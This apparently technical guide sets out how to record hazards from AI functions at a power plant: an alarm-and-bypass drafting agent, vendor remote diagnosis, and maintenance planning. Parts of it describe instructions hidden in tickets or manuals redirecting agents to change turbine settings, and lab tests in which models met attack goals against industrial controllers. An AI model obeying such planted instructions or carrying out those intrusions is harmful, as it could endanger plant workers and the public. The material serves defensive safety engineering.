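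Some LOPAs count the operator's response to an alarm as a layer of protection. If there is enough time to respond, analysts commonly assume that the operator fails to act one time in ten. An agent that buries the alarm removes that layer. If the same agent also drafted the bypass, a single error has removed two layers whose failure probabilities the analysts multiplied as if they were independent. CISA warns that operators who gradually come to rely too much on AI can miss critical safety information because the AI missed it. False alarms also distract operators and can shut a plant down for no reason.

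### The Triton intrusion

The Triton intrusion of 2017 shows why the SIS needs separate network connections as well as separate sensors. Intruders got into the network of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia and reached a workstation that engineers used to program the plant's safety controllers. From there they installed malicious software, later named Triton, on the controllers. Some controllers detected an inconsistency and went to their safe state, which shut the plant down and led staff to investigate. No AI was involved, and nobody was hurt.

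If the intruders' software had worked as intended, they could have made the safety controllers ignore a dangerous condition. Someone who also controlled the ordinary control system could then have created that condition. The last row of the bypass table describes the same hazard, with an agent in place of the intruder.

The safety controllers had a physical key switch that prevents reprogramming in the "run" position, but at this plant it had been in the "program" position. A key switch is a good independent safeguard against an AI agent, as it is against an intruder. An agent with an engineer's password, or one that has followed an instruction hidden in a document, still can't turn a key. The example site should keep function C off any computer that can write to the SIS and keep the key out of the controller except during approved work.

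### What IEC 61511 requires

IEC 61511 covers a safety instrumented system (SIS) from the first hazard analysis until the owner takes it out of use. The owner has to specify what each safety function must do and which safety integrity level (SIL) it needs, keep the SIS separate enough from the ordinary control system that failures there can't compromise it, and test it regularly. The document set that IEC (2026) has sold since February still contains the 2016 edition of the main part, with a 2017 amendment. According to O'Reilly, the 2016 edition added a clause on security vulnerabilities and called for procedures to ensure that staff are competent.

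Control Global's *Latest IEC 61511 second edition updates* points out that changes to an existing SIS also have to meet the standard. Engineers therefore have to work out how function C's proposed higher trip limit would affect safety before an operator can accept it.

The standard also requires owners to control bypasses. Someone must authorise each one, operators must be able to see that it is active, and the owner must compensate for the missing protection with other measures. At the example site, a suitable measure might be to post an operator at the manual fuel shut-off with a separate pressure gauge and no other duties. Two minutes may be enough for that operator, but it is too short for one dealing with other alarms in the control room.

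If function C drafts this measure too, it may write something like "operator monitors drum pressure", which is useless if the operator's screen gets its reading from the transmitter that has drifted. The supervisor who signs the request needs to check where the reading comes from.

### Standards for AI in safety functions

Neither of the main standards was written for trained models. The software part of IEC 61508 (2010 edition) recommends against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above, but gives no method for assessing a trained model. ISO and IEC tried to address this with TR 5469, a technical report that gives guidance but sets no requirements. It is also available as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

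TR 5469 classifies AI by how close it is to the safety function. Its usage levels are labeled with letters, which are unrelated to the letters used for the site's functions.

| Usage level | Meaning | Example at the site (assumed) |
|---|---|---|
| A | The AI is part of the safety system, either making decisions (A1) or only supporting it, for instance with diagnostics (A2) | A model that decides when to shut the fuel valves |
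| B | Developers use the AI to build the safety system | A tool that drafts the trip's specification |
| C | The AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | Function A, which can change how often the boiler needs a trip |
| D | The AI is outside and can't affect the safety function, because the design keeps them apart | A model that forecasts fuel prices on an office computer |

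The report also divides AI technology into three classes. Developers can assess Class I with existing safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, which developers can identify. For Class III, no known set of methods reduces the risk enough. Deep learning models are likely to fall into Class II or III. At usage levels A to C, the model must also finish learning before it enters service, so function A could not keep learning while it runs the boiler.

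Function C belongs at usage level C because its bypass requests can affect a trip. A general-purpose language model probably falls into Class III, and the report offers no acceptable method for Class III at level C. The site could separate function C from the interlocks well enough to bring it down to level D, which might mean that it no longer drafts bypass requests. The report's table is only an example classification, but it is a good reason to ask whether the time saved on paperwork is worth the trouble.

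KAN's *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, a German commentary on an earlier draft of the scheme, objected that the usage levels ignore how much risk the whole system poses. An agent that drafts bypasses for a conveyor belt's guard would get the same level as one that drafts them for a boiler trip. A hazard profile avoids this weakness by recording the consequence in its own field.

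ISO and IEC are developing a successor with actual requirements, TS 22440. *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, describes part 1 as covering both AI inside a safety function and ordinary safety functions that protect equipment run by AI. The comment period for the committee draft of part 3, on examples, closed in April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*.

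The third edition of IEC 61508 is further along. Voting on its first part closed on 13 November 2026, according to IEC's listing for *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), and the 61508 Association expects the new edition in early 2027 (*Standards Development*). A draft scope that BSI, the British standards body, published under the same title as IEC's listing covers Class I AI, and Class II only in combination with TS 22440. If the final text keeps this wording and comes out before TS 22440, developers of Class II models will have to follow TS 22440 while it is still unfinished.

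### Whether a trained model belongs inside a safety function

Engineers disagree about whether a trained model should ever decide when to shut down a plant. The serious proposals involve a fixed model, which stops learning once in service and always gives the same output for the same input. *AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* makes a similar distinction, describing machine learning as potentially deterministic and generative AI as too complex to assess deterministically with present methods.

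The best argument for allowing such a model is that some dangers don't show up as a single reading passing a limit. A flame detector, for example, has to tell a fire from sunlight or hot machinery, and Control Global was already discussing detectors with neural networks in 2016. *Incorporating artificial intelligence (AI) in Safety-critical systems for CO2 capture*, from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU), argues that AI could give early notice when a plant drifts towards a hazardous state. It also argues that some of these features need to be part of the SIS, because the SIS is there to detect hazardous events and limit their consequences. If a model can reliably recognise a danger a minute before any reading passes a fixed limit, leaving it out also puts people at risk.

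Kindermann (2025), head of functional safety at the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs, writes in *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI* that the burden of proof could shift for this reason. Today, anyone defending AI in a safety function would have to explain why they took the risk, but engineers could one day have to explain why they didn't use it. According to Kindermann, some people think that day will never come, while others think it already has, perhaps in applications simpler than self-driving cars.

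The main argument against relying on such a model is that nobody can yet show it is dependable enough. To show by testing alone, with 95% confidence, that a function fails less than once in 100 demands, engineers need about 300 realistic and independent demands without a failure. To show that it fails less than once in 1,000, they need about 3,000. A boiler with one demand every ten years would take 3,000 years to produce 300 demands. A simulator could produce them in an afternoon, but the result would then depend on how accurately it simulates the boiler.

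Data on real process failures are also scarce, which *Failure Detection in Chemical Processes Using Symbolic Machine Learning* (2026) describes as a major challenge in chemical process safety. According to TR 5469, training on a growing number of common cases can steer a model away from rare but equally real ones. This is a particular problem for a safety function, which exists to handle rare cases.

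Nobody runs 300 real emergencies to approve a conventional trip either, but engineers have other grounds for confidence in it. They can read its logic, which may be a single comparison between a pressure and a limit, and they know from experience how often its parts fail. They can't read thousands of trained weights in the same way. The Institution of Engineering and Technology, a British professional body, concludes in *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024) that developers can't show that AI follows conventional good practice and will need other kinds of safety argument. It recommends caution where the consequences could be severe and uncertainty remains.

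One alternative is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) develops a version for reinforcement learning that builds on AMLAS, an earlier method for machine learning. Under AMLAS, a safety argument is meaningful only if it covers the wider system and its surroundings, so a supplier's certificate for a model couldn't replace an analysis of the boiler.

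Another approach is to surround the model with simpler equipment. Myklebust and colleagues present a design, adapted from TR 5469, in which a supervisory component compares the model's output with a safe range and switches to a non-AI backup if necessary. They prefer a human supervisor, to build trust in the system. Human supervision could work for a hazard that develops over hours, but the high-pressure trip has 10 seconds to act, so the switch would have to be automatic. *AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* describes an older form of this idea, in which engineers enclosed complex control devices within a simple logic device that they could test completely.

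For drum pressure, the opponents have the better case. One reading is enough to detect the danger, and a trained model would add uncertainty for little benefit. The supporters' case is stronger for flames and other hazards that no simple limit can detect. A reasonable compromise is to let a model trigger a shutdown but never prevent or delay one. A faulty model could then cause needless shutdowns but couldn't stop the conventional trip from working. Needless shutdowns carry some risk because each one leads to a restart, and the Texas City and Moerdijk explosions both happened during restarts.

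### Checking what function C drafts

Unlike a small fixed model, the language model in function C falls directly under CISA's warning against letting language models make safety decisions. The site can still use it to draft paperwork if something more dependable checks the draft.

In *Safe integration of Large Language Models into industrial process control*, Schall (2026) tested a check of this kind on five simulated industrial scenarios. Language models could only observe the process and propose actions. Fixed software compared each proposal with a list of forbidden actions and with the plant's piping and instrumentation diagram, checking whether the equipment existed, whether anything could operate it, what position it would take on failure and what lay downstream. The models proposed unsafe actions in 10% to 70% of runs, depending on the scenario. The software caught every invalid proposal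 of the types it covered, including those among the 43 test proposals Schall wrote.

The words "of the types it covered" are important for function C. The request to bypass the high-pressure trip could pass every check against the diagram, because the trip exists, technicians are allowed to bypass it and the tag number is correct. The request is dangerous because the pressure really is high. A useful check therefore also needs readings of the plant's current state, from instruments the agent hasn't already dismissed as faulty. The simplest such instrument is a pressure gauge on the drum that a technician reads before anyone signs.

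Better still, the site could add a second transmitter to the trip and design the SIS so that technicians can bypass only one at a time. The other could still shut the fuel valves, so function C's mistake would reduce the protection without removing it.

### The entry for function C

The entry below covers the mistaken bypass request, and all its details are assumed. Function C will need other entries, such as one for burying a low-water alarm.

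| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Function | C: sorting alarms and drafting bypass requests (language model) |
| Path to the process | Draft request → shift supervisor → technician → high-pressure trip. Also: ranked alarms → operator → equipment. |
| Plant state | Normal running at full load. The control system's pressure transmitter has drifted low, so the true pressure is 3 bar above normal. |
| Unsafe action | The agent drafts a request to bypass the high-pressure trip because it takes the trip's working transmitter for a faulty one. It may also rank the related alarm as unimportant. Likely causes: a wrong diagnosis of the disagreement between transmitters; an invented record of an earlier approval; an instruction hidden in a service document. |
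| Consequence | If the turbine stops taking steam during the bypass and the relief valve fails, the boiler may burst and kill people nearby. The station loses up to 400 MW of output. |
| Time to harm | The bypass does no harm until the pressure rises, which could happen at any time while it is active. After the turbine stops taking steam: 14 s to the relief valve's setting and about 1 min 54 s to a possible burst. |
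| Safeguards | Independent: the relief valve, which is mechanical. It fails about once in 100 demands.<br>Independent: a second transmitter on the trip, with SIS logic that allows a bypass of only one at a time.<br>Independent: a key switch for bypasses. It stops the agent from acting alone, but not a supervisor whom the agent has misled.<br>Independent: a light on a separate panel that the SIS turns on during any bypass and the agent can't turn off.<br>Independent only if the supervisor checks a separate pressure gauge: approval of the request.<br>Not independent: an operator watching the pressure on the control system's screen, which uses the transmitter that has drifted.<br>Not available during a full bypass: the high-pressure trip itself. |

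## Recording hazards of vendor remote access

Function D runs on the turbine vendor's computers. The site can't see which model it uses, what instructions it has or what else it reads. The site does control the connection between the vendor and the turbine, so most of this entry concerns who may open that connection and what can travel through it.

### A well-run session

Vendors connect to plants remotely because the people who know a machine best rarely work near it. A turbine maker has the design drawings and has usually seen the same fault on other customers' machines. If the example site's turbine stands idle for a day while a specialist travels, the station loses up to 9,600 MWh of output (400 MW for 24 hours). A specialist who connects remotely may find the fault in an hour.

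Suppose the turbine starts to vibrate more than usual and the vendor's engineer wants to look at its controller. A careful site would handle this in five steps:

1. Request. The engineer names the equipment, the reason, any changes that may be necessary and the time the work will take.
2. Approval. The shift supervisor checks that the plant is in a suitable state and agrees to a fixed period. An operator then switches the connection on.
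3. Intermediate host. The engineer logs in with a personal account and a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. This leads to a jump host, a computer in a buffer network between the plant and the outside world. Only the jump host can reach the turbine controller.
4. Recording. The site stores the engineer's screen and commands where the vendor can't edit them. An operator watches and can cut the connection.
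5. Closure. The operator switches the connection off and compares the controller's settings with those from before the session.

NERC's *CIP-003-11*, a security standard for low-impact grid sites, lists several of these steps as examples of suitable controls, including advance approval, sessions that start only when needed, alerts when a vendor logs in, and recordings. Its examples for ending vendor access range from disabling an account to unplugging a cable. CISA advises owners to route an AI system's remote access through their existing jump host.

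### When the technician is an agent

These steps suit a person who connects now and then. An agent is most useful when it watches the turbine all the time, so the vendor will probably ask for a permanent connection. The site then approves access once, perhaps years before a problem arises, and never closes the session.

The agent may also log in with an account that the vendor's engineers share. If function D collects its data this way, and the account can change settings in the turbine controller as well as read them, then function D's authority level is "read" but only its instructions stop it from changing settings. After an accident, the log would show that someone had used the vendor's account, but not whether it was an engineer or the agent.

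An engineer might make ten changes in a two-hour session, which leaves an operator time to question each one. An agent could send all ten in a few seconds, so the operator would learn about them too late to prevent them.

Function D probably reads service tickets and manuals as well as turbine data, and an attacker could hide an instruction in any of them. If one customer's ticket contained a line about changing a setting at another customer's plant, an engineer who found it would probably phone somebody, but an agent might just make the change. If the same agent handles every customer's tickets, anyone who can file a ticket at any of those companies can send it text.

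The vendor can also replace the model overnight, and nothing at the site would show that the site's earlier tests were run on a different model. Because one vendor serves many stations, a bad update could affect all of them at once, as with the thirty batteries.

### Counting the hours of exposure

An owner can make a first comparison by counting the hours each connection is open. A two-hour session each month adds up to 24 hours a year. A permanent connection is open for 8,760 hours, or 365 times as long. If break-in attempts came at random moments and succeeded whenever the connection was open, 365 times as many would succeed with the permanent connection.

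Real intruders can wait for a session, which reduces the advantage of monthly access over permanent access. Suppose someone steals a vendor's password that works only during sessions. If the vendor cancels it within a day, the chance that a session fell on that day is 12 in 365, or about 3%, so monthly access is about 30 times safer. If the password keeps working for a month or more, a session will occur in that time and the advantage disappears. Requiring a second proof of identity at each login would help more against this intruder than shortening the hours of access.

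The count also covers only one site at a time. A vendor with 365 customers, each with 24 hours of sessions a year, has on average one session open at any moment. An attacker inside the vendor's network may hardly have to wait for a session, though they can't choose which plant they reach.

The hours a connection is open also don't show what it permits. A one-way link that sends out turbine readings all year is open for 8,760 hours but can't carry commands in. Two hours of full access to the controller is enough to do serious damage, and an intruder could leave software behind that keeps working after the session ends. The ratio is useful for comparing two schedules for the same connection, but to compare different kinds of connection, the profile also needs to record what each one lets a user do.

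### The attack on Polish energy sites

On 29 December 2025, in freezing weather, intruders attacked at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company and a heat and power plant that serves nearly half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, a national cybersecurity team, describes how they entered the farms through gateways that let service staff connect from outside. Every gateway was exposed to the internet and required only a password.

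The intruders wiped the gateways afterwards, so CERT Polska couldn't recover complete logs. It notes, however, that companies in this industry commonly reuse accounts and passwords across many sites, in which case one stolen password could have given access to several farms. The farms lost contact with the grid operator but kept generating. According to CERT Polska, the Polish grid would have stayed stable even if all 30 farms had stopped.

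At the large plant, suspicious activity began in March, nine months before the attack. Security software halted the intruders' data-destroying program after it had started on more than 100 machines. The plant had jump hosts, but its gateway stored some users' login details, so an intruder who got past the gateway could reach a jump host without another password. A hazard profile should therefore count a jump host as a safeguard only if it requires a separate login.

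CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, published in August 2026, describes an attack on a second plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people. The intruders reached it from a wind farm through a private cellular network run by the grid operator. Both sites had equipment on the network, and any device on it could contact any other. One controller at the plant still had its factory password. The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months* reports that the intruders explored for 11 days. They then stopped a steam turbine and the plant's water treatment. A monthly vendor session would have had more than a one in three chance of falling within those 11 days.

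Operators restored the plant quickly, and no customer lost heat or electricity. Because maintenance was under way, the staff first assumed a contractor's engineers had made a mistake, and they reported the stoppage only for information. CERT Polska investigated because it knew about the other attacks, and it needed more than three months to work out what happened. Staff had reset the controllers to get the plant running, which erased their logs, and the intruders had wrecked the device they came in through.

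A bad command from function D could look like an engineer's mistake in the same way. The site should send its records of vendor sessions to a separate computer, where neither the vendor nor a hurried reset can erase them. CERT Polska also advises owners to treat a private cellular network they don't control as no more trustworthy than the internet, and to block devices on it from contacting each other. *Poland Energy Sector Cyber Incident Highlights OT and ICS Security Gaps* includes another recommendation from CISA, that owners require their suppliers to enforce password changes.

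The published evidence suggests that AI played only a small role in these attacks. CERT Polska thinks a language model probably wrote part of the program that destroyed files at the manufacturing company. That part was meant to save time but ran more slowly than overwriting each file in full.

### Laboratory tests of AI-run intrusion

Stronger models could shorten those 11 days a lot. Booz Allen, a US consulting firm, tested frontier models on an isolated copy of a manufacturing plant with hundreds of devices, including real controllers and a robotic arm. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* reports that the operators told the models only which network ranges the plant used. The models met all eight of the firm's attack objectives. In one run, a model went from breaching the outer defences to acting inside the control zone in just over 16 minutes.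 A two-hour vendor session would be long enough for seven such intrusions. The test rules required the models to get a person's approval before any physical action.

Firewalls and other defences slowed the models or raised alerts, but the models often found another way. This is good evidence of what the models can do, though a profile's writers would also want to know how often the models fail.

In *PLCBench*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) connected four commercial controllers to four simulated processes and had five families of language model try to cause lasting harm to each process. The models succeeded in 75 of 240 runs (31.3%), with at least one success for every pairing of controller and process. In 98 runs, they never got a valid reading from the controller. In another 62, they changed something that affected the process but couldn't sustain the harmful condition long enough.

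The models in this test started with network access to the controller, as function D does, but they knew far less about the equipment than a turbine vendor does. The simulated processes were also simpler than real ones. The success rate of about 31% is therefore a poor estimate of the danger at any real plant, but it is high enough that plants can't rely on an intruder's lack of expertise.

Among runs that affected the process, 44.2% succeeded when the models had limited information about it and 64.0% when they had more. The turbine data the site sends to its vendor could help an intruder in the same way, so the site should protect these data and send only what is necessary for the diagnosis.

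Attackers have already caused physical disruption without any publicly confirmed help from AI. Help Net Security mentions a recent attack that put a gas-turbine plant in the UK out of action for four days.

### Four ways to connect the vendor

The site can choose between four designs, or combine them.

| Design | What speaks for it | What diagnosis loses |
|---|---|---|
| Data pushed out one way | The agent can watch the turbine all year but can't send anything back | The agent can't run a test or ask for a reading that the site doesn't already send |
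| Brokered sessions, opened on request | Engineers can test and change settings, with approval and a recording | Nobody at the vendor sees a fault that develops between sessions, and help has to wait for approval |
| Model installed on site | Data stay at the plant, diagnosis continues if the internet fails, and the site decides when to update | The model can't compare the turbine with other customers' machines as faults develop, and may have to be smaller |
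| Permanent inbound access | The vendor can investigate and correct a fault at any hour | Nothing, but the connection is open to misuse for 8,760 hours a year |

CISA encourages the first design and suggests asking vendors whether their products can run on site or without a constant internet connection. A model on site still needs limits on what it can change, because it is closer to the turbine than one at the vendor's office, and an update could carry a fault or malicious code into the plant.

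Function D only has to read, so the one-way link suits it, and the vendor's engineers can use brokered sessions for the occasional change. The site would lose some speed, because somebody at the plant has to change what the link sends if, for example, it sends one vibration reading a second and the agent needs a thousand. The delay hardly matters for a fault that develops over weeks, such as a worn bearing. The site can't depend on the vendor for faults that develop in minutes anyway, so it needs its own automatic protection against them.

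The link should be one-way in hardware. A firewall rule that permits only outgoing traffic is weaker, because anyone with administrator rights on the firewall can change it. The intruders at the Polish farms had those rights.

If the vendor's engineer believes a wrong report, they may propose a change that harms the turbine, even when the one-way link works perfectly. The supervisor should therefore check the readings behind the proposed change on the plant's own instruments before approving a session.

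### Contract terms to record

The site can't inspect the vendor's computers, so the profile should record what the vendor has agreed to on four points:

- **Model location.** The contract states where the model runs, which other companies host it, where the vendor stores the plant's data and whether it may train models on them.
- **Notice of changes.** CISA advises that vendors tell customers about signs that their AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. A new model version may show no such signs at first. The contract should therefore require notice before any change to the model, its tools or its standing instructions.
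- **A way to disable AI features.** The operator holds the control, and the turbine keeps running without the agent. The contract says when the operator may use it.
- **A distinct identity in the logs.** The agent has its own account, which no engineer uses. The site can then tell their actions apart and shut out the agent without also shutting out the people it may need to repair the damage.

The site can check the last two terms itself by switching the agent off for a day and reading its own logs, but it has to take the vendor's word for much of the first two. All four terms give the site information it needs to revise the entry, such as notice of a new model. They don't count as safeguards for the safeguards field, because a contract can't stop a command.

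### NERC's rules on vendors

The table shows, in simplified form, which North American rules on vendors apply to each impact class.

| Standard | Impact class | What it requires | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIP-003-9 | Low | Know when vendors have remote access, be able to disable it, and detect malicious traffic in it | In force since 1 April 2026 |
| CIP-003-11 | Low | Also authenticate every remote user, protect login details in transit and detect malicious traffic from anyone | Applies from 1 July 2029 |
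| CIP-005 | Medium and high | Send interactive remote access through an intermediate host with encryption and multi-factor login; be able to identify and disable vendor sessions | In force |
| CIP-013 | Medium and high | Have a plan for security risks from suppliers | In force, with a revision proposed |

The US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approved CIP-003-11 on 19 March 2026 (FERC, 2026). The order took effect on 26 May, but companies have until 1 July 2029 to comply. One reason for the delay, according to NERC's *CIP-003-11 Implementation Plan* (2024), is that companies may already have invested heavily in systems for CIP-003-9, and changing large numbers of sites again may take considerably more time and money. Folkerth (2026) thinks even three years may be tight for medium and large companies, writing in *The Lighthouse*, a column from the regional body ReliabilityFirst. An intermediate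 version, CIP-003-10, applies from July 2028 and mainly deals with virtual machines.

All 1,673 US companies subject to these standards will have to comply with CIP-003-11. FERC estimates the one-time cost to a small company at about $34,000, including paperwork. Two members of the public objected that the standard requires companies to detect intruders without requiring them to respond. FERC declined to add response requirements, pointing out that companies must already have incident response plans and that NERC is working on further guidance. The objection still matters for function D because CIP-003-11 sets no time limit for disabling vendor access, so a site could comply with a procedure that takes an hour even if the agent can do harm in seconds.

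The standard does not define a "user". Folkerth says the word could cover a person, an operations centre or agentic AI, and that the aim is to allow no outside access without authentication. On this reading, function D would need to authenticate like any other user. Folkerth also recommends treating outside workers as vendors unless they go through the same hiring checks and training as employees and use company-managed equipment, and a vendor's agent meets none of these conditions.

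CIP-005 is stricter but may fit agents less well. NERC has long defined interactive remote access as access by a person, and the rules on intermediate hosts depend on that definition. Alrich (2016) quotes FERC's warning that machine-to-machine connections outside these rules might reach a grid control system without credentials or encryption. NERC has since required owners to be able to identify and disable both interactive and machine-to-machine vendor sessions. But if an agent starts its own sessions, they might still count as machine-to-machine, and the requirements for an intermediate host and multi-factor login would then not apply.

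NERC's *CIP-013-2 Implementation Guidance* (2020) limits the supply chain plan to medium- and high-impact systems. According to a presentation by Texas RE, another regional body, the plan must cover several matters that would also belong in an agent's contract. For example, vendors have to say when one of their representatives should lose access, and both sides have to coordinate controls on remote sessions that the vendor starts. The wording leaves open whether an agent is a "representative". FERC's *Order No. 912* (September 2025) gave NERC 18 months to close gaps in the supply chain rules, and Fortress Information Security's *NERC CIP-013-4 and the Next Wave of Supply Chain Risk* describes the revision NERC has proposed in response.

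The example site would be in the low class, so only CIP-003 would apply to it. Its owner could still apply the intermediate host from CIP-005 and the supplier terms from CIP-013 to the agent, whether or not the agent counts as a person.

### The entry for function D

The entry below covers a harmful command sent through the vendor's shared account, and all its details are assumed. A wrong setting in the turbine controller closes the steam valves while the boiler is at full load. The pressure then rises at the same rate as in the entry for function C. Function D will need other entries, such as one for a wrong diagnosis that the vendor's engineer acts on.

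| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Function | D: diagnosing turbine faults off site, for the turbine's vendor (language model) |
| Path to the process | Agent → vendor's shared account → permanent remote connection → turbine controller → steam valves. No person approves the change. The intended path, through a report to the vendor's engineer, needs a separate entry. |
| Plant state | Normal running at full load. The hazard is worse if the high-pressure trip is in bypass, which the vendor may not know. |
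| Unsafe action | The agent changes a turbine setting although its job is only to read, and the steam valves close. Likely causes: an instruction hidden in a ticket or manual; a new model version that uses its tools differently; confusion between two customers' turbines. An intruder with the same account could do the same. |
| Consequence | The station loses up to 400 MW of output, and the boiler needs its high-pressure trip. If the trip is in bypass and the relief valve fails, the boiler may burst and kill people nearby. Other stations with the same vendor may be affected at the same time. |
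| Time to harm | Output falls within seconds. From normal pressure: 10 s to the high-pressure trip, 20 s to the relief valve's setting and 2 min to a possible burst. |
| Safeguards | Independent, once installed in place of the permanent connection: a hardware one-way link for turbine data. It blocks every command from the agent.<br>Independent: a switch in the control room that disconnects the line for engineers' sessions and is normally off. It gives no protection during a session.<br>Independent: the high-pressure trip, unless it is in bypass, and the relief valve. They protect the boiler but do not keep the station running.<br>Independent only if it has its own login and the vendor can't administer it: the jump host.<br>Not independent: the agent's instruction to read only, and any limit enforced by the vendor's software.<br>Too slow: an operator who watches the session and cuts the connection.<br>Useful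 only afterwards: session recordings on a separate computer. |

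## Recording hazards during maintenance windows

The entries for functions A to D describe a plant in normal operation, and function E plans the work that interrupts it. A maintenance window is a planned period in which staff take equipment out of service, change it or test it. During that period, many of the assumptions behind the other entries may be false.

### What changes in a window

Suppose a crew at the example site spends two days replacing a bearing in feedwater pump 2A while pump 2B feeds the boiler at full load. During that time, the boiler has no spare pump. Technicians may also use those days to test a trip, which they must bypass, raising the risk as in the entry for function C. People also have their hands inside machinery that would crush or scald them if someone started it or opened the wrong valve.

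Readings also become unreliable. To calibrate a drum-level transmitter, a technician might apply a test pressure equivalent to a level of 700 mm while the true level is 500 mm. If nobody has switched the level controller to manual, it will cut the feedwater in response. Function A receives the same 700 mm reading with no indication that it comes from a test.

Some readings disappear altogether. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Event Notification Report for March 24, 2008* (2008) includes a case from the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania, where planned maintenance made safety displays unavailable. Three people died in a worse case in 1999, when an operator at the Olympic Pipeline Company in Washington state was working on the SCADA system while the pipeline was running. According to Control Global, the system slowed down so much, without the operator knowing, that critical data reached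 the screen only after the pipeline had ruptured.

Drawings go out of date too. If the new bearing needs a different cooling-water line, the plant drawings that Function E works from will be wrong from when the crew fits it until somebody revises them.

### One pump out of two

The loss of a spare is easy to underestimate. Assume that faults make each pump unavailable 1% of the time and that the pumps fail independently. Both are then unavailable for this fraction of the time:

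0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

When neither pump is down for maintenance, the boiler has no feedwater 0.01% of the time, or about 53 minutes a year. While pump 2A is disassembled, the boiler has no feedwater whenever 2B is unavailable, which is 1% of the time, or 100 times as often.

A short window can therefore contribute as much risk as the rest of the year. If planned work keeps 2A out of service for 88 hours, or 1% of the year, the boiler's expected time without a working pump is about 53 minutes during that window and about 52 minutes during the other 8,672 hours.

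Real pumps also share a power supply, a water source and a maintenance crew. If a tenth of each pump's unavailability comes from causes that stop both at once, both are out about 0.11% of the time in normal running, and taking one out for maintenance raises this only about ninefold. The risk during the window is still 1%. The multiple is lower only because the second pump was giving less protection than it seemed to.

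Function E could greatly increase risk through scheduling alone. Suppose the low-level trip normally fails 0.005 of the time, and Function E schedules a test of it for the same afternoon as the bearing job. In normal running, the chance that the boiler has neither feedwater nor a working trip at a given moment is 0.0001 × 0.005, or 1 in 2 million. With one pump removed and the trip in bypass, it is 0.01 × 1, or 1 in 100, which is 20,000 times higher, although each job may be acceptable by itself. A planner who approves the two orders on different days could easily miss the combination.

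### Locks, permits and the return to service

Plants have long had procedures for all this, and an agent that plans maintenance has to fit into them.

Lockout and tagout protect the people doing the work. An operator stops pump 2A, opens its electrical breaker, closes the valves on either side and drains the water between them. Each crew member then fits a personal padlock to the isolation points and keeps the key. Someone tries to start the pump to confirm that it can't run. A tag gives the worker's name and warns others to leave the equipment alone, but it doesn't physically stop anyone.

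Whoever plans an isolation also has to know what else it will switch off. NRC's *Hatch 2 3Q/2008 Plant Inspection Findings* (2008) describes an isolation at the Hatch nuclear plant in Georgia whose full effect staff hadn't worked out, and the main control room lost ventilation equipment. The NRC judged the safety significance very low. The same mistake with a cooling-water valve could be serious, and a language model working from an old drawing could easily make it.

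A permit to work is a signed agreement between the operators and the crew. It lists the equipment, the job, the isolations, the hazards and the hours it is valid. The crew signs it back when the work is finished, or hands it to the next shift.

Management of change covers changes that will remain after the maintenance window ends. Replacing a pump bearing with an identical one doesn't require it. If a different bearing needs a new cooling line or a different alarm limit, engineers review the effects before making the change, and revise the drawings, procedures and training before the pump runs again.

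To return the pump to service, the crew removes its tools and locks, operators refill the pump and restore any protection they disabled, and somebody tests it before declaring it available. A mistake at this stage probably caused the Piper Alpha disaster of July 1988, according to Lord Cullen's public inquiry. Staff on this North Sea oil platform had taken one of two pumps out of service and, under a separate permit, removed its relief valve. When the other pump stopped that evening, the night shift restarted the first one, knowing about the pump's permit but not the valve's. Gas leaked out where the valve had been and exploded, killing 167 people. An agent that looked up the pump's permit would have made the same mistake unless somebody had linked it to the valve's.

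Returning one machine to service can also stop another that is running. In one event summarized by the NRC, operators at a nuclear unit running at 98% power were filling a condensate pump for use later that day when an air bubble escaped into the system and tripped the pumps feeding the reactor. The water level dropped and the reactor shut down automatically. According to a report from Hatch in the NRC files, apparently on the same event, the condenser was at about 0.2 bar while the isolated pump was at atmospheric pressure, about 1 bar. The operators had opened the valve only partway, to fill the pump slowly, but the reactor's water level began to fall at about the same time.

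The investigators traced the fault to the written procedure. An agent that copied the procedure accurately into a work order would have copied the fault too, and a planner who checked the order against the procedure would not have caught it.

Handover errors can be simple. NukeWorker's *Power Reactor Event Number* (2010) reproduces a September 2010 report from Hatch, in which staff removing tags from a cooling system reconnected it to a water tank. Several alarms sounded in quick succession, and the staff found water on the floor coming from a vent valve.

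### Florida, February 2008

On 26 February 2008 a field engineer at a Miami substation was investigating why a high-voltage switch had malfunctioned. To time the switch as it opened, the engineer disabled both levels of local protection: the relays that normally disconnect a fault and the backup for a breaker that fails to open. The engineer then operated the switch while it was live. An arc formed and grew into a short circuit.

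With the local protection off, equipment at other substations had to isolate the fault. This took 1.7 seconds, a very long time for such a fault, according to the final report by FRCC (2008), Florida's regional reliability council. Voltages collapsed around Miami and two nuclear units tripped. Florida lost 22 transmission lines, about 4,300 MW of generation and about 3,650 MW of customer demand, figures that FERC (2010) repeats. Automatic load shedding accounted for about 2,300 MW of the lost demand and probably prevented a wider blackout. Everyone had power again within about three hours.

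A false reading contributed. The switch's insulating gas was low, but the red indicator that should have popped out as a warning had failed. FRCC thinks a working indicator would probably have stopped the job. As at Texas City, an AI assistant would have received the same false information.

T&D World's *Florida Outage* (2008) reports the utility's preliminary finding that the engineer acted without authorization and against standard procedures. FRCC's later report agrees that the action broke the documented practice, but adds that neither the engineer's supervisors nor the grid's operators had adequate procedures for approving it. FRCC's account is more useful for a hazard profile because it identifies a missing step that a site can add. NERC (2008) sent an advisory about the disabled relays to the whole industry that June.

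FRCC also found that no practical method can fully monitor protection circuits that contain test switches. An agent reading every signal from that substation might therefore have had no sign that the protection was off. This kind of bypass appears in the agent's data only if a person records it.

### Hatch, March 2008

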